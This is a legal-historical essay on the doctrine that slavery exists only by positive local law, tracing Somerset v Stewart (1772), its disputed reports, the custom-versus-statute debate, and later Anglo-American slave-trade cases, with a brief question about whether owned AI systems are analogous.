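# The theory that property in persons exists only by local law, and whether it applies to owned AI systems

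## The case of James Somerset and the doctrine drawn from it

Judges and politicians in Britain and the United States developed the positive-law theory of slavery between 1772 and the American Civil War. They held that slavery was so contrary to natural right that only the positive law of a particular place, meaning a statute or a long-settled custom, could create it. Where no such law existed, there could be no slaves, and a master who took a slave there lost his title. Lawyers could therefore free particular people without denying that slavery was lawful in Virginia or Jamaica. Slaveholders replied that all property depends on local law in the same way.

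Most who held the doctrine traced it to *Somerset v. Stewart*, a 1772 English judgment by Lord Mansfield, Chief Justice of the Court of King's Bench.

### What the court decided

This account follows the historian George Van Cleve's *Somerset's Case and Its Antecedents in Imperial Perspective* (2006). Slave traders took James Somerset from Africa in 1749 and sold him in Virginia to Charles Steuart, a Scottish merchant who later became a senior British customs official. (The law reports spell the name Stewart.) Steuart brought Somerset to England in 1769. Somerset escaped two years later, but Steuart recaptured him, decided to sell him in Jamaica, and in late November 1771 had him in chains aboard Captain John Knowles's ship, the *Ann and Mary*, in the Thames. Allies of Granville Sharp, an Anglican campaigner against slavery, asked Mansfield for a writ of habeas corpus, an order that makes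 a jailer produce his prisoner in court and justify holding him. Mansfield issued it on 28 November.

In his written justification, called the return, Knowles stated in substance that there were great numbers of slaves in Africa and that colonial law treated them as goods an owner could sell. According to the return, Steuart had bought Somerset under that law, had come to England on business and meant to go back. Somerset had left his service and refused to return, so Steuart had put him on the ship to be kept safely until it sailed. Courts of the time generally had to accept the facts in a return, so the question narrowed to whether these facts, if true, entitled Knowles to hold Somerset. If so, the court had to send him back to the ship; otherwise it had to let him go. Steuart made no claim under a contract of service and, as Mansfield pointed out, relied entirely on a right to Somerset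 as a slave.

Mansfield plainly did not want to decide the case. He had seen five or six similar cases end in settlement, and he told the parties that Steuart could end this one by freeing Somerset. He also suggested that the merchants take the matter to Parliament. He put the number of slaves in England at 14,000 or 15,000, and at £50 a head a ruling that freed them all would cost the owners more than £700,000. But West Indian planters were paying for Steuart's defence, and a London newspaper reported that he had promised them not to settle. They wanted to know whether English law would protect their investment. Their attempt to get a statute from the House of Commons failed within days.

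On 22 June 1772 Mansfield gave judgment in about two hundred words. He reasoned that holding a man by force to sell him abroad was so high an act of dominion that it was lawful only if the law of the country where it happened recognised it. He also held that moral or political reasoning could not introduce slavery. In Capel Lofft's report, which became the standard one, Mansfield called slavery "so odious, that nothing can be suffered to support it, but positive law". The men who took notes in court disagree about his exact words. He could not say that the law of England allowed or approved what Knowles had described, so he discharged Somerset.

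The order released Somerset and nobody else. In 1785 Mansfield remarked that he had decided only that a master could not carry his slave out of England by force. Van Cleve, who compared the newspaper reports of 1772 with a newly found manuscript report of that later remark, concludes that Mansfield never meant to free the slaves already in England. They would have stayed in what Van Cleve calls "near slavery", a lifelong service that they had not chosen and that their masters could sell, but with limits on how brutally the masters could punish them. On this reading Mansfield kept quiet about their status on purpose, so that each side could find what it wanted in the judgment. This is an inference from silence, and nobody has found a manuscript of the judgment. The inference is still fair, because in a slave case the year before the judgment Mansfield had told the parties that he thought uncertainty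 on the point desirable.

The sentence about positive law went beyond what the order needed. To keep the *Ann and Mary* from sailing with Somerset aboard, Mansfield had only to find that English law gave a master no power to send a slave out of the country. He spoke instead of slavery in general, which included slavery in the colonies. At least thirteen British newspapers reported the case, as did twenty-two of the twenty-four colonial papers that one historian sampled. Courts on both sides of the Atlantic cited it, with approval or without, for nearly a century. Most readers and judges took from it the general statement about slavery and positive law.

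### The law before 1772

English judges had given no consistent answer until then. Between 1696 and 1706 Chief Justice Holt ruled in several cases that nobody in England could sue for a man as if for lost goods, and in one of them he declared that a black person became free on coming into the country. Yet Holt also let a master sue anyone who deprived him of a slave's service, and he advised one unsuccessful seller to plead next time that the sale had taken place in Virginia, where the common law of England did not apply. Slaveowners wanted a firmer rule. In 1729 the Crown's two law officers, Philip Yorke and Charles Talbot, declared that neither coming to England nor baptism freed a slave, and that the master could compel him to return to the plantations. They cited no authority and gave no reasons. Mansfield observed during the Somerset hearings that they had dealt with the matter in Lincoln's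 Inn Hall after dinner, and probably without much accuracy. But Yorke later became Lord Chancellor Hardwicke, and in *Pearne v. Lisle* (1749), a dispute over fourteen slaves in Antigua, he defended the opinion from the bench. He argued that if setting foot in England freed a slave, then every slave in the colonies was already free, because the colonies were also subject to English law. He concluded instead that slaves were property in both places. To answer him, Somerset's lawyers needed to show that the law of slavery could differ between England and the colonies.

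### The terms

Municipal law, in this argument, is the internal law of one state, as opposed to the law between states. Both the Virginia rule that made Somerset saleable and the English law of false imprisonment were municipal law. Positive law is law that holds because a legislature enacted it or a community long practised it, not because reason or justice requires it. Its opposite is natural right, or the law of nature, which is what people hold to be right by reason alone, whatever any state has enacted.

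The law of nations, now called international law, rests on the general practice and consent of states. If it had obliged every country to respect every other country's titles to slaves, Mansfield would have had little to decide. It did not apply, so he faced a question of conflict of laws, the rules by which a court decides whether to apply its own law or a foreign one. English courts applied foreign law quite readily. Even Serjeant Davy, who argued for Somerset, reminded the court of Hardwicke's view that if a foreigner died owning English stocks, the court should divide them according to the law of his own country.

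Comity is a state's voluntary recognition of another state's laws inside its own territory, so a court may refuse it. Francis Hargrave, a young barrister for Somerset, described the idea without using the word when he told the court that it should admit the local law of another place where no very great inconvenience would follow, and otherwise not.

### One reason and three claims

The full positive-law theory holds that slavery is contrary to natural right because it takes from a person a liberty that he would have if no legislature had ever met. On that ground, it makes the following three claims.

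1. Origin: local law creates the right. Steuart owned Somerset because the law of Virginia made people saleable, and the price he had paid would have bought him nothing without that law.
2. Silence: without such a law there is no right, and a judge may not supply one by analogy or for convenience. No English statute or custom let a master seize a servant and sell him overseas, so Knowles could not hold Somerset for that purpose.
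3. Reach: the right stops at the border. If Steuart had taken Somerset from Virginia to a country with no slave law, his title would have ended on arrival, even if nobody there had ever passed a law to end it.

Somerset's counsel had made most of this argument before Mansfield spoke. A barrister named Alleyne told the court that slavery "is not a natural, 'tis a municipal relation", which is tied to certain places and ends when the parties move to a country without the same regulations. The court approved his distinction. Hargrave argued that England had never admitted a new kind of slavery, because there would have been legal remedies to go with it and there were none.

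James Wallace, for Steuart, drew the opposite conclusion from the same silence in the law. He argued that traders bought slaves in Africa because no law forbade it, not because a positive law allowed it, and that nobody had shown the court an English law against slavery either. He assumed that an owner may keep whatever no law takes from him, whereas Hargrave's default was that a man keeps his liberty until some law takes it away. Mansfield's closing words support Hargrave, since he discharged Somerset on finding that English law did not approve the detention and never had to find that it forbade it. Because slavery is odious, the burden of producing a law falls on the master. Without that reason, it is hard to see why Wallace's default would be worse than Hargrave's.

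The three claims are logically separate, so one can be true of a kind of property while another is false. Mansfield's own example from the bench was marriage, which is not property but illustrates the point. Each country prescribes its own forms for a wedding, so every marriage owes its existence to local law, yet a couple who marry properly in one place are married everywhere. The claim about origin therefore holds for marriage, but the claim about reach does not. Property in horses, like all property, may exist only because some legal system recognises it. But judges convict horse thieves without looking for a statute about horses, and a rider who crosses a frontier still owns the horse, so the claims about silence and reach both fail.

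All three claims are true of a royal monopoly on the sale of salt. The grant creates it, no court would presume such a monopoly without a grant, and it has no force in the next kingdom. Yet hardly anyone would class a salt monopoly with slavery as an offence against natural right, so the claims can hold where that reason is missing. The reason can also be present where the claims fail, since a judge might think slavery a great wrong and still enforce a foreign master's title out of comity.

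### The doctrine in 1842

Seventy years after the judgment, an American congressman stated the doctrine in resolutions prompted by a slave revolt at sea. In November 1841 some of the 130 slaves aboard the brig *Creole*, sailing from Virginia to New Orleans, rose against the crew. One slave dealer died in the fighting, and the ship put in at Nassau in the Bahamas, where the slaves were free under British law. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, demanded redress from Britain. On 21 March 1842 Joshua Giddings, a representative from Ohio, responded with nine resolutions in the House, printed in *The Life of Joshua R. Giddings*. In the fourth he wrote that slavery is an abridgment of the natural rights of man, that it therefore "can exist only by force of positive municipal law", and that it is confined to the jurisdiction of the power that creates it. The House censured him by 125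 votes to 69.

In a speech of 4 June 1842, printed with his speech *The Florida War*, Giddings applied the doctrine to the *Creole* captives in each jurisdiction they passed through. On the slave ship from Africa they were slaves in fact but free in law, because only whips and chains held them. When they entered Virginia, its code made them slaves in law as well. When the *Creole* passed from Virginia to the high seas, only the laws of Congress applied, and Giddings argued that no slavery could exist under those laws.

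That last step relies heavily on Congress's silence, but Congress had not been entirely silent. An act of 1807 regulated the coastwise slave trade in vessels of more than forty tons and required their masters to file manifests. Giddings's biographer replies that Congress could regulate the traffic without extending the law of slavery beyond the slave states. Hargrave had faced the same difficulty in 1772, when Steuart's side argued that Parliament had shown English approval of slavery by establishing a company to trade in slaves. Hargrave answered that the establishment and its consequences were local. Both replies depend on a distinction between a law that acknowledges slavery and a law that creates it, and a slaveholder had good reason to call that distinction too fine.

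AI systems have owners too. A company that builds one holds the model weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the system behaves, and controls them through intellectual property, secrecy and contract. All of these rest on some jurisdiction's municipal law. Does the company's ownership of an AI system depend on local recognition in the same sense as Steuart's ownership of Somerset did?

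## What counted as positive law

The lawyers who quoted Mansfield's sentence disagreed about what counted as positive law. Some thought long practice was enough, and others wanted an act of a legislature. If practice was enough, the theory freed a small number of people whose masters had taken them across a border, but if an act was required, slavery in Virginia was in doubt as well. Mansfield's exact words bear on the question, and the versions of them differ.

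### The reports of the judgment

English judges in 1772 did not check the reports of their cases, as Lincoln's Inn's *The Decision and Legacy of Stewart vs Somerset* explains, so historians depend on what listeners wrote down. The legal historian James Oldham compared five versions of Mansfield's judgment in 1988, and Van Cleve added reports from about a dozen newspapers. Some newspapers reported that Mansfield had freed every slave brought into the country, and others that he had ruled only that a master could not force a slave aboard a ship. Van Cleve sets these short notices aside as possible hearsay, which leaves three fuller versions.

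In Capel Lofft's report of Somerset v Stewart (1772), only positive law can introduce slavery, and no moral or political reason is enough. Positive law "preserves its force long after the reasons, occasion, and time itself" that produced it have been forgotten. Lofft was a committed opponent of slavery. According to the archive of Lincoln's Inn, a London society of barristers, he joined in 1770 and did not become a barrister until 1775.

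Several newspapers printed a second version, a detailed report, within days of the judgment. In it Mansfield spoke about the powers of judges and said that courts could not now introduce slavery by mere reasoning from natural or political principles. The third version is a manuscript that a senior barrister, Serjeant Hill, copied from the notebooks of a junior one, John Balguy. In this version Mansfield said that slavery could never have rested on such principles. It ends with the statements that slavery is so odious that "it must be construed strictly" and that no master in England had ever been allowed to send his servant abroad.

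In all three accounts, Mansfield calls slavery odious, denies that reasoning could establish it, and names positive law as its only basis. The accounts differ on whether he was describing what judges may do or how slavery begins everywhere. In one, he wants judges to take slavery strictly, and in another, the "immemorial usage" that supports it.

Historians have relied on different versions of the judgment. Wiecek (1974), in *Somerset*, treats Lofft's text as canonical, which suits his subject because he traces what later lawyers made of the case, and Lofft's was the text they had. The editor of Howell's *State Trials* took the judgment from Lofft, as the reprint in Famous Trials' *The Sommersett Case* records, and American judges cited it from there. Oldham prefers the Hill manuscript, and Lincoln's Inn describes Hill's notes of cases as very reliable. Van Cleve objects that Hill probably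 copied the manuscript from another man's notes in 1774 or later, and gives no sign of having compared it with anything.

Van Cleve prefers the detailed newspaper report, partly because Mansfield could easily have had it corrected and nobody seems to have attacked it as inaccurate. These are arguments from silence, but he has better evidence in the notes of Justice Ashhurst, who sat on the case. The notes agree with the report in several places. Samuel Estwick, the London agent for Barbados, also used the report in the 1773 edition of a pamphlet attacking the judgment. If Estwick, an advocate for slaveowners, had relied on a bad text, Hargrave, who was writing on the other side, could easily have pointed that out.

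According to the archive of Lincoln's Inn, manuscripts and newspapers bear out Lofft's version of the operative part of the judgment, which twentieth-century historians had suspected him of inflating to serve his cause. The choice of text matters less to the meaning of positive law than the long dispute might suggest. Mansfield required positive law in every full version, and each version is compatible with the view that a very old custom could supply it.

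### A new ground, and why Mansfield chose it

For about a century before this, English lawyers had asked whether a slave fitted the common-law rules of property. Their usual test was trover, an action for damages against someone who wrongfully keeps the plaintiff's goods. It succeeds only if the law regards the thing as property. In *Butts v. Penny* (1677) a man sued in trover for ten slaves and a half-share in another. According to Van Cleve, the court allowed the action because merchants bought and sold such people as goods and because they were infidels, so that baptism would presumably have freed them. After Holt rejected trover for slaves, his court in *Smith v. Gould* (1706) still let a master sue for the taking of his captive and prove the claim by showing that he had bought the man. The judges disagreed about which action a master should bring, but none of them asked what enactment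 had made the man a slave.

Van Cleve concludes that the positive-law ground was new in 1772. Mansfield could have said instead that the common law of England forbade slavery. Van Cleve thinks Mansfield deliberately avoided this because he would then have had to say whether the common law applied in the colonies. On Hardwicke's view that it did, a ban in England would have made slavery unlawful in Jamaica too. William Blackstone, author of the standard treatise on English law, held that the American colonies were conquests outside the common law. Many colonists regarded the common law as their birthright and resented this view. By making slavery depend on positive law, Mansfield could reject it in England and leave it alone in Jamaica without choosing between Hardwicke and Blackstone.

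The new ground also let him decide the case in his own court. He had told the parties that it would go to the Twelve Judges, the combined bench of the three main royal courts, even if his own colleagues were unanimous. In June he dropped the plan. Van Cleve infers that he feared a fight that would end in the House of Lords.

Mansfield may also have believed what he said. *Harrison v. Evans* (1767) concerned the City of London's practice of fining Protestant Dissenters who declined to serve as sheriff, although a statute barred them from serving. Mansfield told the Lords that nobody could derive persecution for conscience from reason, and that "it can only stand upon positive law". He used the same formula there five years before *Somerset*, about a different wrong and with no slaveowners to placate, which is the best evidence that he chose the words with care.

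Van Cleve goes further and argues that Mansfield meant to devalue slave property throughout the empire. If slavery depended on each colony's law, slaves had more reason to run away to places without it, and Parliament might abolish it without paying compensation. Steuart's backers saw the danger. A London paper reported in May 1772 that if English law did not confirm the colonial laws on slaves, no man of sense would put money into "so precarious a commodity". Mansfield must have foreseen such effects, but Van Cleve's evidence that he wanted them is circumstantial.

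Mansfield's 1785 remark that he had ruled only on forced removal came in *R. v. Inhabitants of Thames Ditton*, a dispute about a pauper. The manuscript report that Van Cleve used adds his reason, which was that English law had never let a lord force even a villein, the hereditary serf of medieval England, to leave the country, and a master could have no greater power over a slave. On that account, the result follows from the law of villeinage, and the sentence about positive law was unnecessary. Wiecek also counts only two points as decided, the ban on forced removal and the slave's right to use habeas corpus against it.

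Rutherford, in *Slavery and Reparations. The Relevance of James Somerset's case in 1772*, defends the narrow reading against campaigners who cite the case to show that slavery was always unlawful in England. The narrow reading correctly describes what the court ordered. Van Cleve replies that it leaves out part of the reasoning, because Mansfield tested every use of force against Somerset by English law, whatever his status had been in Virginia. The positive-law theory in any case grew from Mansfield's reasons, and he did not say in 1785 that they had been wrong.

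### Custom or statute

Somerset's lawyers used "positive law" to mean legislation. Serjeant Glynn said that any new form of slavery would need a statute, and Hargrave argued that nobody could establish slavery in England until the legislature intervened. Mansfield adopted their principle but used the term more broadly. He described positive law as keeping its force after everyone has forgotten when and why it began, which sounds like custom, since a statute normally has a date. Van Cleve reads him as meaning either a statute or its equivalent, immemorial usage.

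American judges took the same view. In *Commonwealth v. Aves* (1836), a Massachusetts court had to decide whether a visitor from New Orleans could keep a slave child named Med in Boston and then take her home. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw quoted Mansfield and explained that positive law in this sense could be "as well understood customary law as the enactment of a statute". He thought a community's tacit acquiescence was enough to give a rule its force.

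That is sensible for positive law in general, but it causes trouble when the subject is slavery. Wherever masters have held slaves for a few generations and nobody in authority has objected, there is acquiescence, though not by the slaves. Any society that practises slavery then has a law of slavery by practising it, so the claim that there is no right where the law is silent would protect only people whom masters brought into places where slavery was unknown.

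People held slaves openly in England before 1772. Van Cleve cites a 1685 notice in the *London Gazette* for a runaway black boy in a silver collar engraved with his owner's coat of arms, and a sale of eleven slaves in Liverpool in 1766. In 1771 Mansfield remarked during a trial that he had granted several writs of habeas corpus to deliver black people to masters who claimed them as property. If acquiescence was enough to make slavery part of positive law, Steuart had a fair case.

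Mansfield could avoid this result only by being strict about custom. Van Cleve explains that because slavery was odious, a usage had to meet a stringent standard before a court would accept it as a basis for slavery, and English practice did not meet it. Colonial practice would have had difficulty meeting it too. English settlers reached Virginia in 1607, so no custom there could have been immemorial when Steuart bought Somerset in the colony. It seems that a colonial master held to the same standard would have needed a statute.

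### Massachusetts and Virginia

The Massachusetts Body of Liberties of 1641, quoted in the historian Richard Hildreth's *Despotism in America*, banned slavery except for lawful captives taken in just wars and "such strangers as willingly sell themselves, or are sold, unto us". The words "or are sold" cover almost anyone whom a slave trader brought ashore. Hildreth calls the provision an express sanction of slavery and the slave trade, and the earliest colonial legislation on the subject.

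Shaw described the same ordinance as a ban with two exceptions, for captives in just wars and for convicts, and did not mention strangers whom others had sold. He therefore thought that slavery had "crept in" without any law, from the general custom of the European colonies. As evidence, he cited a 1646 order in which the colony's legislature condemned man-stealing and sent some Africans back to Guinea at public expense. Hildreth had examined what appears to be the same case. A Boston crew had joined some Londoners on the African coast, landed a small cannon, attacked a village on a Sunday and carried off prisoners. The petition to the legislature accused the ship's officers of murder, man-stealing and Sabbath-breaking. Nobody accused them of trading in slaves, because the colonists thought it lawful to buy slaves and a crime to steal them. Hildreth's argument is stronger than Shaw's on both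 the text of 1641 and this episode.

But the law of 1641 lapsed when the colony lost its first charter, and the legislature never re-enacted it under the second. From then on Massachusetts fits Shaw's description, because the assembly passed acts that took slavery for granted without ever defining who could be a slave. An act of June 1703 made masters who freed slaves without following certain rules pay for the freed slaves' support. Another, of October 1705, taxed the import of slaves and refunded the tax if the owner sold them in another colony within a year. When slaves sued for their freedom before the Revolution, masters produced bills of sale and pointed to laws of this kind, and juries found for the slaves. These verdicts are weaker evidence about the law than they look, because masters may not have tried hard to win. Shaw repeats an earlier chief justice's remark that they defended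 such suits only faintly, since a discontented slave was worth little and a master did not have to support a slave who had won his freedom in court. Shaw could not say exactly when slavery had ended in the state, but he was sure that the constitution of 1780 had ended it if nothing had done so earlier.

In Virginia, slavery was practiced well before it was legislated. *Despotism in America* dates the first sale, of twenty Africans from a Dutch ship, to 1620 (historians now say 1619). More ships followed. The buyers did not think they needed a local law to hold these people and their descendants forever, and more than forty years passed before a Virginia statute distinguished slaves from other servants. If positive law means statute, nobody in Virginia was lawfully a slave during that time. If it includes custom, someone has to decide when the habits of a few planters became the law of the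 colony.

### Hildreth and Spooner

Some antislavery writers accepted the first alternative and took it to its limit. The 1854 edition of Hildreth's *Despotism in America*, first published anonymously in Boston in 1840, included an examination of the legal basis of slavery in each colony. North Carolina's assembly had never defined who could be a slave, and the state's constitution of December 1776 did not mention slavery. Maryland did have colonial acts that sanctioned it, but Hildreth held that they had never been in force, because the charter allowed the assembly to make only laws that agreed with the law of England. This made his argument far more radical, because a master needed a statute to have title, and even a statute might be invalid if the colony had lacked the power to pass it.

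Hildreth's opponents thought it absurd to question the legality of slavery when everyone had admitted it since the colonies began. Hildreth answered that everyone in England had admitted it too, and for longer, until *Somerset*. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts *Somerset*, because they must then explain why long acceptance counted for more in Maryland than in London.

Lysander Spooner, a Massachusetts lawyer, published *The Unconstitutionality of Slavery* in Boston in 1845. The book covers the colonial charters and statutes before turning to the Constitution. Spooner conceded that one act of Parliament strongly implied that slavery was allowed in the English settlements on the African coast, apparently in line with local custom. He denied that this helped American masters, since slavery was a local institution wherever it existed and only "positive and explicit legislation" could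 carry it to another part of the empire. Under this test, a law that merely assumed slavery could never establish it.

An obvious objection is that Parliament had repeatedly assumed slavery was lawful. Van Cleve notes that a 1732 act classed slaves in the American colonies, including Virginia and Maryland, as property for the payment of debts. Under Spooner's rule such an act does not make slavery lawful, but the rule needs its own defence, because lawyers do not normally ignore what a statute plainly takes for granted. The defence has to be that slavery is so great a wrong that a court should never find it by implication. This is a moral premise about how to read law, and anyone who rejected it would also reject the result.

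Many opponents of slavery accepted the premise but rejected the result. Giddings had accepted that the *Creole* captives were slaves in law while they were in Virginia. The Boston abolitionist Wendell Phillips answered Spooner in print in 1847. He thought that a judge who found the law wicked should resign rather than pretend it was something else. The two men disagreed partly about what "law" meant. Spooner held that a command violating natural right needed unmistakable authority before it was law at all. Phillips looked at what legislatures passed and courts enforced, and by that test slavery in the South was plainly lawful.

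Mansfield would not have followed Hildreth or Spooner either. He was trying to leave colonial slavery undisturbed, and he could hardly have done so if he thought it lacked positive law. Shaw's treatment of Massachusetts suggests a workable middle position, in which a practice becomes positive law once public authorities act on it, as the assembly did when it taxed slaves and regulated their release. For England, Van Cleve's reading of the word "strictly" is helpful. He suggests that Mansfield may have wanted clear authority for each power that only a slave's master would claim, not just for servitude in general. England had tolerated a kind of lifelong bondage, but Steuart could show no settled rule that let a master ship a servant abroad for sale. Virginia, by contrast, had a full slave code by the time Steuart bought Somerset there.

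This position does not support the early Virginia planters' claim to the Africans they held for life between the first sale and the first statutes. On Hildreth's evidence, that claim rested only on the planters' own practice.

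## Why slavery was singled out as contrary to natural right

The early Virginia planters' ownership of horses and tobacco also rested only on their own practice, and nobody doubted those titles. Lawyers who argued that owning slaves required a statute, but owning horses did not, relied on Mansfield's description of slavery as "odious".

Lawyers already called a rule odious if it imposed a penalty or took away a liberty, and they read such rules narrowly and favourable ones generously. Mansfield extended this idea to disputes that no statute or precedent covers. A common-law judge normally decides these from principle, analogy or convenience. But if slavery is contrary to natural right, a judge cannot establish it this way, because reasoning from principle leads to freedom. Only a community's positive law could establish slavery, and without such a law the person remains free.

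Judges had the same reason to read slave statutes strictly, since inferring a power that the legislature had not granted would mean supporting slavery by their own reasoning. Spooner wanted courts to look for another meaning before reading a law as authorising anything contrary to natural right.

### Religious persecution in 1767

Mansfield had already reasoned like this in *Harrison v. Evans*, a case about the City of London's fines on Dissenters. *Specimens of Argumentation* (Baker, 1897) reprints his speech with an account of the dispute. To pay for a grand house for its Lord Mayor, the City set the fine for declining to serve as sheriff at £600. It then elected wealthy Dissenters, whom the Corporation Act barred from office because they had not taken the sacrament in the Church of England within the past year. The City had collected £15,000 this way when Allan Evans refused to pay. He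 lost in the City's courts and won on appeal, and the City took the case to the House of Lords.

The City relied on the maxim that a man cannot plead his own wrongdoing as an excuse. It argued that Evans had disqualified himself by his own fault, because Parliament had once required everyone to take the Anglican sacrament. Mansfield looked for a law that still made this a fault. The Toleration Act had lifted the statutory duty from Dissenters like Evans. The common law could make his conduct a crime only through usage or principle, and Mansfield found that neither did. He accepted that the principles of natural and revealed religion were part of the common law, but he thought nobody could derive from them a power to punish people for their opinions about how to worship. Persecution therefore needed positive law, and because Parliament had withdrawn that law, Evans owed nothing.

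Mansfield treated the Corporation Act as valid, since Evans's defence was that the Act kept him out of office. But he read the Toleration Act very broadly. The City argued that Parliament had only exempted Dissenters from certain listed penalties. Mansfield replied that Parliament had made their worship lawful, with many consequences it had not mentioned, such as the validity of a legacy to a Dissenting congregation. He was willing to extend a liberty by inference, but not a persecution. In this speech he listed usage separately from positive law, so by "positive law" he probably meant statute, a narrower sense than he gave the term in 1772.

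### The slave-trade cases

Britain and the United States passed acts against the Atlantic slave trade in 1807. Their ships then began to seize slave ships under foreign flags, and the owners sued to get them back. Judges had to decide whether a violation of natural right had any legal effect on a foreigner.

In *The Amedie* (1810), an English appeal court considered a claim to an American ship. Sir William Grant held that the slave trade could not, "abstractedly speaking", have a legitimate existence. But Britain could not legislate for other countries, so a claimant could succeed if he proved that the law of his own country allowed the trade. The owner of the *Amedie* failed because the United States had banned it. In *The Diana*, a Swedish owner later recovered his ship and cargo because Sweden had not banned the trade. Dyer (2012), in *Somerset and the Antislavery Constitutional Tradition*,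 finds the logic of *Somerset* in Grant's rule. The match is close, since under both an owner had no claim unless local law supported it.

Sir William Scott, who had decided *The Diana*, took a different course in *Le Louis* (1817), heard in the High Court of Admiralty. The French ship had sailed from Martinique in January 1816, and the British cutter *Queen Charlotte* captured it off the African coast in March. According to the charge, the captain had bargained for twelve slaves but not yet loaded them, and his crew killed eight of the cutter's men. A British court in Sierra Leone condemned the ship, declaring the owners' title forfeit. On appeal, the Crown relied on *The Amedie* and argued that no court should help claimants whose hands were stained with blood.

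Scott gave the ship back. He held that a nation at peace may search foreign ships only if they are pirates, and that slave traders were not pirates because they did not plunder every country's coasts and vessels indiscriminately. He also held that the trade did not break the law of nations, because a judge had to take his standard of morality from "general and ancient and admitted practice", treaties and the formal acts of states, and the trade was not criminal by that standard. Nor had anyone proved that France had banned the trade by the time of the capture.

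Scott detested the slave trade, but he refused to "procure an eminent good by means that are unlawful". The historical project Securing Europe, Fighting its enemies reports that the British government then stopped equating slave trading with piracy and relied on search treaties with Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands. Such treaties gave the consent that Scott required before a British ship could search a foreign one in peacetime.

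Joseph Story, a justice of the United States Supreme Court, declined to follow Scott when he heard *United States v. The La Jeune Eugenie* (1822) in the federal circuit court at Boston. Lieutenant Robert Stockton of the American navy had seized the schooner off West Africa in May 1821. It flew the French flag, and its papers named owners in Guadeloupe. It carried no captives, but witnesses described a movable deck, fetters and enough water for two hundred men for a month. Story had no doubt that it was on a slave-trading voyage.

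Story derived the law of nations first from general principles of right and justice, and turned to custom for matters morally indifferent or doubtful. In his view, a principle of justice is already part of the law of nations, and a court may enforce it unless the nations have relaxed it by their general practice. He argued that the slave trade broke such principles at every stage. It began with kidnapping and wars fought to take captives. It carried off at least 50,000 people a year, and at least a quarter of them died before reaching a market. He also thought the nations had withdrawn whatever consent they once gave. Nearly every maritime power in Europe had condemned the trade, and France had called it repugnant to natural justice in a treaty with Britain. Story concluded that the trade was an offence wherever a foreign government did not protect it. He did not extend this to slavery itself,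 which he said an American judge could not declare unlawful in all circumstances.

One objection to Story's rule was that if the slave trade broke the law of nations, no government could protect it. Story answered that states are equal and have no common superior, so a state may do wrong within its own affairs and leave other states without a remedy. This answer preserved his rule, but it also let any government override natural justice by licensing the trade.

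Story rejected the owners' claim and handed the ship to the French consul. A *Harvard Law Review* note, *International Norms and Politics in the Marshall Court's Slave Trade Cases* (2015), points out that President Monroe's administration had pressed him heavily to do so. The note treats his discussion of the law of nations as unnecessary to the result, because France had also banned the trade and its ban was enough to defeat the owners. That is right, but Story relied on both grounds and presented neither as an aside.

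### The captives of the *Antelope*

The Supreme Court took up the question in *The Antelope* (1825), and this time people's freedom depended on the answer. A privateer with a Baltimore crew had robbed an American slave ship, several ships flying the Portuguese flag and a Spanish slave ship, the *Antelope*, off the African coast. In 1820 an American revenue cutter caught the *Antelope* near Florida with about 280 Africans aboard and took it to Savannah. The Spanish and Portuguese vice-consuls claimed the captives as their countrymen's property, while the United States government argued that the captives were free.

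Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in the Court's opinion, reproduced by Justia, that it "will scarcely be denied" that the slave trade was contrary to the law of nature, because every man has a natural right to the fruits of his own labour. But he tested the law of nations by general usage. Europe and America had carried on the trade for nearly two centuries without censure, so he concluded that every nation had acquired a right to it. Because all nations have equal rights, Russia and Geneva alike, none can take that right from another. Each can give it up only for its own people, so the trade remained lawful for those whose governments had not forbidden it.

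That did not settle who owned these captives. A treaty required the United States to return property rescued from pirates to any Spanish owner who proved his title. Francis Scott Key, one of the government's lawyers, argued that possession may be enough to prove ownership of goods but not of men, who are free by the law of nature. He said a claimant had to show a law that made them property and that he had acquired them under it. John Berrien, for the claimants, started from the opposite presumption, as Steuart's lawyer had in 1772. He argued that the slave trade was lawful because "there is no general compact inhibiting it".

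The justices split three to three on whether the Spanish evidence was enough. A tie leaves the lower court's decree in place, so the Spanish claimants won in principle, but the Court left the question unsettled. They received fewer people than the lower court had awarded, because Marshall cut the number of captives on which their share was based from 166 to 93, the lowest the testimony supported. He also reduced the share in proportion to the deaths since the capture, which Dyer puts at 114 among all the captives.

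Marshall rejected the entire Portuguese claim to at least 130 people. No Portuguese owner had come forward in five years, and he inferred that the real owner belonged to another nation and was using the Portuguese flag as cover. The remaining captives went to the United States government, which eventually freed them and sent them to Liberia.

Marshall could therefore condemn the slave trade and still return some of its victims to slavery. He thought a court could enforce a rule against Spaniards only if Spain, or nations generally, had accepted it, and natural right was not such a rule.

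### The law of nature and the law of nations

Marshall held that a practice violates the law of nature if reason condemns it, whatever governments do, but violates the law of nations only if governments have agreed, by their practice or by treaty, to forbid it. He found that the slave trade violated the law of nature but not the law of nations, because governments had not agreed to forbid it.

The positive-law theory requires only that slavery be contrary to the law of nature. It is a theory about what a judge should do when his own law has no rule on the question, so Mansfield could discharge Somerset without finding that Virginia had broken any law that bound it. If slavery had also been contrary to the law of nations, Virginia could not have made it lawful by statute, and the claim that local law creates the master's right would have been false.

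Someone who accepts *Somerset* can therefore accept Marshall's general reasoning, including his statement that a nation's legislation "can operate on itself alone". The treatment of the Spanish share is harder to accept, because those captives were in the custody of an American court, under a treaty about property, and the dispute was over whether people could be property.

When international law is silent, each government is free to do as it likes, which protects the independence of states. Mansfield's rule instead protects individuals, by leaving each person free when a country's own law is silent. Berrien's argument was plausible because he applied the rule for governments to a dispute about whether particular people were slaves.

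### Who decides what is odious

Mansfield called slavery odious in 1772, while Parliament still supported the slave trade. Grant was more cautious in *The Amedie*. He said that no court could properly have called the trade illegitimate while British law allowed it, and he relied on Parliament's declaration, made when it abolished the trade, that the trade was contrary to justice and humanity. If judges always had to wait for the legislature, the premise that slavery is contrary to natural right would be useless wherever the legislature sided with the masters.

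But a judge who relies on his own reason has to explain why it should count for more than a planter's. William Sullivan, who represented the owners of *La Jeune Eugenie*, argued to Story that someone born into a society of masters and slaves would hardly discover by the light of reason that God forbade the source of his daily bread. Story's best answer was to hold French subjects to what France had said. For a time a judge could have done much the same with Americans. Sullivan told the court that he did not mean to justify slavery. In 1819 Roger Taney, who as Chief Justice would write the proslavery opinion in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), called slavery "a blot on our national character". A judge who relies on such admissions is not imposing a private opinion, though they do not prove that slavery is wrong.

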